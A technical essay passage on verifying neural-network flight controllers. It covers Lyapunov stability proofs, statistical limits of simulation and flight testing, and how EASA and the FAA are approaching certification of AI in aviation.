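The method rejects many good controllers. For instance, it rejects n(x) = −x, whose slope has magnitude 1, even though the next state is −0.5x, which is stable. The method is even more conservative in higher dimensions, because the proof allows each input to affect each output independently with a slope of up to L. With 12 states and 4 commands, it guards against networks up to √48, or about 7, times as steep as the limit permits. Gu and Kumar reduce a different source of conservatism, the estimate of the trained network's slope,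 which was too pessimistic to be practical in the older version of the method.

The guarantee is asymptotic stability from a known region, even while the parameters vary. It assumes that the policy receives the full state and that parameter changes don't move the equilibrium. For a hovering quadcopter, the second assumption holds for changes in drag or moment of inertia, but not weight. A heavier payload needs more thrust to hover, so the old command no longer keeps the aircraft in place. Steady wind also moves the equilibrium. The quadcopter's equations also compute thrust directly from rotor speed, with no motor lag.

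### A learned policy with a sliding-mode controller

Another approach leaves the network unchanged and adds a controller that can override it. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (Sayyed and Sinha, 2026) uses this to recover a simulated F-18 from a spin. Sliding-mode control defines a variable s from the tracking error, its rate and its integral, such that the error decays if s stays at zero. The controller pushes s towards zero with a command that doesn't fade as s gets small. The total command is the learned policy's command plus ζ times the sliding-mode command.

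With V = ½s², their theorem gives

V̇ ≤ −ζK|s|^(3/2) − (ζε − δ − d)|s|

where K and ε are gains, δ is the largest harm the learned policy can do and d is the largest disturbance. If ζε is greater than δ + d, V falls wherever s isn't zero. Nothing about the network has to be verified, since δ follows from the limits on its commands.

The controller in the simulations doesn't always meet this condition. It sets ζ to 1 when an angle is more than 0.05 radians (2.9°) from its target, and to 0 once the aircraft is close enough. With ζ = 0, the condition becomes 0 > δ + d, which fails, so the theorem doesn't cover the last 2.9°, where the learned policy flies alone. Sayyed and Sinha justify the 2.9° threshold by observing that the policy behaves well within it in simulation.

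Further out, the condition can be met, but it is demanding because the gain ε has to outweigh the policy's worst command and the worst disturbance combined. The paper, however, introduces ε as a small number. The proof also uses the command before actuator limits are applied. If the sliding-mode controller commands 40° of elevator and the elevator stops at 25°, V may not fall, although the abstract claims stability under saturation.

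In the printed equations, the sliding-mode command subtracts the acceleration that the policy's command would cause, so the policy's contribution cancels out when ζ = 1. The controller would then switch between sliding-mode control far from the target and the learned policy close to it. In the simulated spin recovery, however, the combined controller was almost as fast as the learned policy alone, while sliding-mode control alone took 8–10 s longer. This is hard to reconcile with such a switch, so the program may differ from the printed equations.

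The proof covers three angles and their rates, which are six of the model's eight state variables. It leaves the other two, airspeed and flight-path angle, to settle by themselves at fixed throttle. Sayyed and Sinha argue that both will settle because their rates of change stay bounded, but a quantity with a bounded rate of change can still grow without limit.

In 1,000 simulated recoveries from random starting states, the angle of attack ended 0.21° below its 20° target on average, and mostly within half a degree. The combination is almost as fast as the learned policy alone and moves the control surfaces much more smoothly. It also reduced the overshoot with a partly trained policy. All the results for the fully trained policy come from a single training run, with simplified actuators.

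### Bounds for a policy that learns in flight

The Delft pitch controller changes its weights up to hundreds of times per millisecond, so neither a one-off verification nor a fixed slope limit covers it. In the 2026 version of the companion paper, Li and van Kampen prove that the error in the network weights is ultimately bounded for the controller with a smoothness penalty. Their Lyapunov function sums the squared differences between the current actor and critic weights and a set of locally optimal weights, and doesn't include angle of attack or pitch rate.

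Bounded weights don't imply a stable aircraft. A network's weights can stay constant at values that make the loop diverge, as k = 0.8 does in the one-state system. The proof also assumes that the step cost and the network inputs, which include the angle of attack and pitch rate, stay bounded, so it can't establish that flight stays bounded.

The argument has problems even as a statement about weights. The weight errors are supposed to fall within a bound, but that bound depends on upper limits for the same errors. The final step shows that the Lyapunov function decreases when one part of the critic's error is large, but it doesn't cover the case where the critic is accurate and the actor is far off. The proof also treats the optimal weights as constant, although Li and van Kampen note that they vary with the flight state.

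Some of the other assumptions are similar to those disputed in adaptive control. The proof requires signals that keep exciting the networks, as the sine-wave reference and the early shaking of the control surface do in the simulations. An autopilot holding a constant angle of attack would provide almost no excitation. The proof also assumes noise-free measurements, which excludes the kind of sensor disturbance that worried Rohrs and colleagues.

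The theorem limits the learning rates, although Li and van Kampen say these limits are hard to check numerically for a cascaded controller with a filter. Other things being equal, the actor's maximum learning rate is inversely proportional to λ, the weight on the smoothness penalty. The theorem assumes that λ is constant, but in the simulations it starts at zero and grows as the controller flies, so a learning rate that satisfies the limit at take-off could exceed it a few seconds later.

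## What simulations and flight tests can show, and what aviation authorities ask for

A proof cannot show that its assumptions hold on the real aircraft, so engineers also test the controller, first in simulation and then in the air. Flight tests include effects that the equations leave out, but engineers can run only a limited number of them, and each covers only some of the aircraft's possible states. Aviation authorities have to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and they are still writing the rules for neural flight controllers.

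### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails in an unknown fraction p of trials. The chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that could plausibly hide behind a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, fewer than 1 in 20 series of n trials would have no failures. One failure in the n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

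Sayyed and Sinha simulated 1,000 spin recoveries. If every one succeeded, the failure rate is below 0.3% at 95% confidence. Long and colleagues checked a million cart-pole states without finding a failure, so the share of failing states is below 0.0003% at the same confidence. The two percentages measure different things, because the first is a share of flights and the second a share of states. If a controller took 1,000 steps per second and met states as though they were drawn at random from the tested region, a failing share of 0.0003% would mean one failing state every five and a half minutes on average. The 0.0003% therefore doesn't measure how often the aircraft would get into trouble, though a failing state need not lead to a crash, since V may fall again at the next step.

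The same argument applies to failures per hour. If the controller fails at a rate of λ per flight hour, the chance of T hours without a failure is e^(−λT), so a record of T failure-free hours puts λ below 3/T. For 100 failure-free hours of flight tests, that bound is 3% per hour.

In both Europe and the United States, rule 25.1309 requires catastrophic failures in large transport aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which means about one in a billion per flight hour according to the official guidance. Testing to that level would take three billion hours without a failure. That is 342,000 years for one aircraft, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000 flying day and night, and a change to the software would restart the count. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument about life-critical software in 1993, as did Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini. In a Bayesian version, someone who starts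 with no idea of the failure rate and then sees T hours without a failure should give only a 50% probability to another T hours without one.

So authorities don't expect a software developer to demonstrate the one-in-a-billion figure by testing. That target applies to failures whose probability an engineer can calculate, such as two hydraulic pumps breaking down on the same flight. For design errors in software, authorities instead require a development process that is stricter when an error would have worse effects.

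A simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 processors can cover three billion flight hours in 12.5 days, but the result applies only to the simulated aircraft. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits something that would make the real aircraft diverge, such as the one-step delay that destabilised x' = 2x + u, running it for three billion hours does not reduce that chance.

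Manufacturers can nevertheless use simulation as formal evidence in some areas, such as handling qualities. EUROCAE's *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL*, an industry standard for aircraft that take off vertically, sets out a structured way to do this.

### The tests have to resemble the flights

The bound 3/n holds only for the distribution from which the engineer drew the trials. In the earlier system x' = 2x + u, the policy u = −1.5x clipped at ±1 recovers from any deviation below 1 and from none above it. Suppose gusts cause normally distributed deviations.

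| Standard deviation of x | Share of starts beyond 1 | Failures expected in a million tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00006% | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.086% | 860 |

If the test gusts have a standard deviation of 0.2, a million tests have a 56% chance of producing no failures. An engineer who saw none would correctly conclude that the failure rate under those gusts is below three in a million. But if the gusts in service are 50% stronger, the failure rate is nearly 300 times that bound.

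An engineer can estimate how often rare failures occur with fewer runs by testing mostly at large deviations and giving each failure less weight the rarer that deviation is in service. The estimate still depends on the assumed distribution of deviations, because the weights come from it.

The trials must also be independent. Each state in a flight follows from the one before, so the 10,000 steps of a 10 s flight with the Delft controller are not 10,000 independent trials. It is safer to count the whole flight as one trial.

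Choosing the controller by its test results also invalidates the bound. Suppose a team trains 20 policies, each of which fails in 0.3% of runs, and tests each one 1,000 times. Each policy has only a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the team picks that policy and reports the bound from the same runs, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. Testing the chosen policy on a fresh set of runs would restore it. Retraining after a failure also calls for fresh runs, because the earlier successes came from a different controller.

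### A probability of stability from recorded flights

The theorem that Han and colleagues published in 2026 uses the average change in V over M recorded flights of T steps, not a count of failures. It needs three assumptions about the system:

- As time passes, the distribution of states settles to a single long-run distribution.
- Flights may start from any state in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium.
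- The distribution approaches its long-run form at least at a certain speed, described by an exponent s between 0 and 1, whichever policy is flying.

The tester controls whether the second assumption holds. The third is harder because nobody can determine s from a finite set of flights, and a system that drifts away once in a thousand hours looks settled in every flight before the drift.

If the average decrease in the data is at least ε, the theorem puts the probability of stability at no less than

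1 − exp(−2M[(ε − 2T^(s−1)b₁)/b₂]²)

Here b₁ = (α₂ + α₃)C and b₂ = (2α₂ + α₃)C, where C is a cap on the squared deviation and α₃ is the small constant in the decrease condition. The largest value V can take is α₂C. The term with T accounts for the finite length of flights, and b₂ measures how much the change in V can vary.

The cart-pole experiment supplies values for all of these: C = 1,000, α₃ = 0.005 and ε = 0.0001. V is at least 0.01 times the capped squared deviation, so α₂ is at least 0.01 and b₂ at least 25. Make the flights infinitely long, which is the most favourable case. A probability of 95% then requires

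M = ½ ln 20 × (25/0.0001)² ≈ 94 billion flights

Han and colleagues used 20 flights of 250 steps in each round of training. Even if those flights had been infinitely long, the formula would give a stability probability of about six in ten billion.

The number is so large because a decrease of 0.0001 has to be detected among possible changes of up to 25, and the number of flights grows with the square of that ratio. Han and colleagues note that lowering the cap, C, tightens the bound, but that the cost stops rising beyond the cap, which gives training less information there.

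The requirement on T also contains a mistake. For the shortest flights it permits, the bracket in the formula contains −ε instead of a positive number. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the formula gives these flights the same probability as infinitely long ones. Doubling the required value of T^(1−s) would fix this, but not the contradiction between the theorem's conditions.

In simulation, the trained policy brought the cart and pole to rest from several starting positions, while the standard algorithm, REINFORCE, left the cart unsettled and the pole oscillating. Strictly, though, the expected squared deviation cannot tend to zero under a policy of this type, as the theorem requires. The policy picks a push of −10, 0 or +10 N at random, and each option always has some probability, so it will eventually push a cart that is already at rest in the right place.

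### A probability from a model of the noise

*Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) assumes that the equations and the noise are known, and derives the probability of stability from a proof. The Lyapunov function V must decrease on average from every state in the set where V < c, except the equilibrium, and the solver dReal checks this for the whole set. If the check succeeds, a system that starts at x₀ in the set has a probability of at least 1 − V(x₀)/c of staying in the set and converging to the equilibrium.

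If V never rises on average, its expected value stays at or below V(x₀), even if we stop tracking it when the state leaves the set. V equals c at that moment, so the probability of leaving, multiplied by c, is at most V(x₀).

How strong the result is depends heavily on V. Take a deviation that decays at a rate of 1 per second while noise shakes it in proportion to its size:

dx = −x dt + 0.5x dB

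where dB is the random step of Brownian motion. With V = x² and c = 1, a start at x = 0.1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 1. To get that down to one in a billion, the start would have to be within 0.00003 of the equilibrium. But V = |x|⁹ never rises on average either (9 is the highest power for which this is true here), and with it the bound at x = 0.1 is already one in a billion. The system is the same in both cases. A neural V that training has shaped only to cover a large region could easily give a much weaker probability than the system deserves.

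This is one of the few ways to get a number like one in a billion without billions of hours of testing. The number is only as accurate as the noise model, especially for the most extreme gusts, where flight data are most limited. Su and colleagues also assume that the noise vanishes at the equilibrium, but turbulence continues after the aircraft reaches its target angle.

### Learned controllers in the air

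In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) flew a neural controller on a Skywalker X8, a small flying-wing drone with one control surface on each wing. The surfaces move together to pitch the drone and in opposite directions to roll it. The controller had to hold commanded roll and pitch angles outdoors. The researchers believe they were the first to show this with reinforcement learning on a fixed-wing aircraft in free flight. Of the earlier fixed-wing experiments they found, two studied perched landings and one controlled only the pitch of an aircraft held in a wind tunnel.

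Bøhn and colleagues trained the policy in simulation with soft actor-critic and then flew it without further learning. It performed comparably to ArduPlane, a widely used conventional autopilot. Training took only three minutes of simulated flight data, but the simulator had taken far longer to get right. Its aerodynamic model came mostly from wind-tunnel tests, and they adjusted it repeatedly after trying controllers in the field.

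Simulating a significant actuator delay and varying the aircraft dynamics from one training flight to the next were both crucial for transfer to the real drone. The importance of the delay agrees with the one-state example. The policy's inputs also include its own previous commands, the remedy that worked in that example.

The flights show that the simulator's remaining errors did not destabilise the drone in the conditions flown, but they are weaker evidence of convergence. The reward depends only on whether four quantities are within bounds. The policy earns most of it for keeping roll and pitch within 3° of their targets, and the rest for keeping both angles' rates of change below 4.3° per second. A permanent oscillation of ±2.9° with a period of 5 s stays within every bound and would earn the full reward, so the training does not require asymptotic stability. Good tracking in flight is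 therefore evidence of something closer to ultimate boundedness.

A Lyapunov proof for this controller would be a long way off. At each step, the policy takes in 14 quantities from each of the last 10 steps, 140 numbers in all. Some are redundant, but past measurements that affect the next command are part of the closed loop's state, and the largest neural Lyapunov proofs that use real equations of motion have eight state variables. The short memory helps the policy infer how the drone is responding that day, which may make the real aircraft safer, but it also makes the closed loop too large for current verifiers to handle.

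In the flight test of online-learning control laws on a Cessna Citation research jet, a large-aeroplane design, the controller kept changing its weights, so the test record covers a sequence of controllers rather than one. A well-behaved flight shows that this sequence stayed under control from that day's starting weights, with that day's manoeuvres and weather. The sequence would be different on another flight, and it would be unwise to assume that it would behave the same way, because the Delft simulations were sensitive to small changes in settings.

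Neither team trained its controller with a decrease loss. For a controller trained that way, a flight test could check the accuracy of the aircraft model, the one part of the proof that a verifier has to assume. With the policy and V frozen, an engineer can compute V from the recorded flight and compare its fall with the model's prediction. In the linearised pitch model, V should drop by about 0.6 in half a second from an angle of attack of 1°. If it drops by only 0.2 on the aircraft, the decrease condition has held, but the model is wrong by more than sensor noise would explain.

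### Margins for conventional control laws

An older way to allow for a wrong model is to measure how much the control loop could change before it became unstable. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the control response can rise or fall. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle at the frequency where the loop's gain is 1. The US military specification long used as a benchmark requires a gain margin of 6 decibels, a factor of two in either direction, and a phase margin of 45° over the normal range of speeds.

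Suppose x' = 2x + u, and the command u = −1.5x is multiplied by a factor g. The next state is then (2 − 1.5g)x, which is smaller in magnitude than x when g is between 0.67 and 2. The gain margin is therefore 6 decibels upwards but only 3.5 downwards. The phase margin is 29°, equivalent to a delay of 0.62 of a step.

No other gain would meet the specification. The best, k = 1.73, gives a gain margin of 4.8 decibels in each direction and a phase margin of 30°. The time step is too long for the controller to do better, because a deviation doubles between commands. If the controller acted often enough for the deviation to grow by less than 41% per step, the phase margin could reach 45°.

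A decrease loss doesn't produce margins by itself. Training with the hinge loss, a required fall of 10% and a small penalty on the command stopped at k = 1.051. V falls at every state, and the policy would pass verification, but the loop would be unstable if the control surface were 5% less effective than in the model. No control engineer would accept this gain margin of 0.4 decibels. Varying g in both training and the proof fixes the problem. Requiring the same 10% fall for every g from 0.7 to 1.4 forces k above 1.50. Lag can be included too, but it adds state variables.

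With a neural policy, the margins also change from state to state, because the slope of the network does. An engineer can linearise the loop at many flight conditions and compute the margins at each. Bøhn and colleagues used a similar linear analysis to compare their controller with the conventional autopilot. This method has the same weakness as any other sampling of states, but its results are in units that certification engineers already use.

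### What Europe has proposed

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on a proposed regulation and a concept paper. The regulation would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal was published on 10 November 2025, according to EASA's paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026).

The proposal covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* lists reinforcement learning among the techniques that EASA will add later, so the drone controller and the Delft controller are outside the proposal's scope. Ke and colleagues use supervised learning, fitting their multicopter policy to pairs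 of states and computed commands. Yang and colleagues train without labelled commands by differentiating a loss through the equations of motion, and it isn't obvious which category that belongs to.

Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

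The concept paper is further ahead. EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and Level 3 AI. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 it can act by itself under human oversight, and at Level 3, which EASA calls advanced automation, the human user may be remote or absent. A neural flight controller doesn't fit this scale well, because the pilot's ability to disconnect it suggests Level 2, but nobody can supervise 1,000 commands per second.

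Concept papers aren't binding, and EASA said Issue 02, published in 2024, was not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". But EASA was already applying the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project where the ordinary rules have a gap. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the new regulation, names Issue 02 as its basis.

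#### Uncertainty within declared limits

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog post on the opening chapters of Issue 03, describes EASA's reasoning. EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify the behaviour of a learning system, and aims to keep the uncertainty bounded and managed. The developer declares the conditions in which the system will operate, called the operational design domain, and then has to show that the training data or scenarios represent those conditions and that the system also works in situations not covered in training. Scrutiny increases with the harm a failure could do. An applicant who can show that the AI makes flying safer overall may get the required assurance level lowered by one step. This is never allowed where a failure would be catastrophic, so a controller that alone keeps an airliner stable would presumably not qualify.

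Lyapunov proofs are an exception to the general pessimism about exhaustive checks. For a small network and a few state variables, a verifier can cover every state in the region, though only for one property and only in the model. The certified region resembles an operational design domain, but an operational design domain is a list of conditions, such as speeds, heights and weather, while the certified region is a sublevel set of deviations from one equilibrium at one flight condition. A controller for a whole flight envelope would need many such regions, or a proof with speed and height as extra variables.

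EASA lists verification, robustness testing, performance monitoring and configuration control among the parts of AI assurance. Configuration control means tracking which version of a system is in service, which is straightforward for a frozen network. But a controller that updates its weights hundreds of times per millisecond becomes a new version with each update, so the version an authority examined is replaced before takeoff. An applicant would have to get approval for the update rule and its limits instead, and the theory for the Delft controller doesn't yet bound the aircraft's motion.

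The word "stability" can have different meanings in these documents. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome*, which describes the agency's research project on approving machine learning, includes a task on verifying the "robustness/stability" of algorithms and models. In machine learning, a stable model is usually one whose output changes little when its input changes a little, which has no direct connection with the stability of an aircraft. In the one-state system, the network with policy u = −0.8x is more stable in this sense than the one with u = −2.5x, because its output changes less for the same change in input. Yet the state grows by 20% per step under u = −0.8x and halves under u = −2.5x.

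#### Room for a Lyapunov argument

Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. An applicant can therefore offer a verified Lyapunov function as part of the evidence, but the objectives don't specify how much weight it will carry.

One principle in EASA's conference paper could help this approach. An AI-based tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is reliable, if something else fully and independently verifies its output. A program that trains V fits this description. V doesn't fly the aircraft, and how the program found V doesn't matter as long as a separate verifier confirms the conditions. The verifier itself would then have to be shown to be reliable. Yang and colleagues found a bug in an earlier verification program,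 and rounding errors would also be hard to explain to an authority.

### The United States and the joint industry standard

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal work on the subject later than EASA, in about 2022. It starts from particular applications, whereas EASA starts from general standards. The FAA works out the requirements for each applicant's system through an issue paper, which records how the project will deal with a question the existing rules don't settle. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance concentrates on the evidence needed for specific uses, leaves broader standards for later, and distinguishes systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service. This case-by-case approach may suit a first neural controller with a Lyapunov proof, since the argument would concern one aircraft with one set of equations, but the next applicant can't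 count on the same treatment.

A joint group from EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE is writing a common standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In 2021, the group published a statement of concerns about AI in safety-related aviation systems. EASA has named the group's work as one of the inputs for its own accepted methods of compliance. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (June 2026), a set of workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the end of 2026 as the standard's planned publication date.

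### Claims that Lyapunov evidence could support

V can also serve as a monitor in flight. Computing a quadratic V for the pitch model takes only a few multiplications, so a flight computer can check at every step whether the aircraft is still inside the certified region. When V gets close to its value at the region's edge, a conventional controller takes over. That controller must be able to recover the aircraft from every state in which it might take over, including states slightly outside the region if the sensors are noisy or the switch takes time. This arrangement resembles the independent oversight system that, according to mefby, EASA describes for some Level 3 applications.

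The table sets out what an applicant could reasonably claim from each kind of evidence. No authority has published such a list.

| Evidence | Claim it could support | What the applicant would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| V falls along a few simulated flights | The controller worked on those flights | Nearly everything |
| n sampled states or flights, no failures | The failing share is below 3/n in the model, for the distribution sampled | That service conditions match the distribution, and that the model is right |
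| A counterexample search finds nothing | The obvious failures are gone; no number follows | The same, plus an independent set of tests |
| A verifier's proof for a fixed policy | Every start in the region converges in the model, or ends within a stated bound | That the model is right, and that the verifier is sound |
| The same proof with ranges for gain, delay and gusts | The controller is robust to every combination in those ranges, though with gusts it may only stay within a bound | That the real aircraft lies within the ranges |
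| A proof with a noise model | The chance of leaving the region is at most V(x₀)/c | That the noise model is right, including its rare extremes |
| V computed from recorded flights | The model's predicted decrease matches the aircraft in the conditions flown | Conditions not flown |
| V monitored in flight | The aircraft is inside the certified region now | A backup controller that can recover from the handover |
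| A bound on the weights of a controller that learns in flight | The weights stay bounded | That the aircraft's motion does too |
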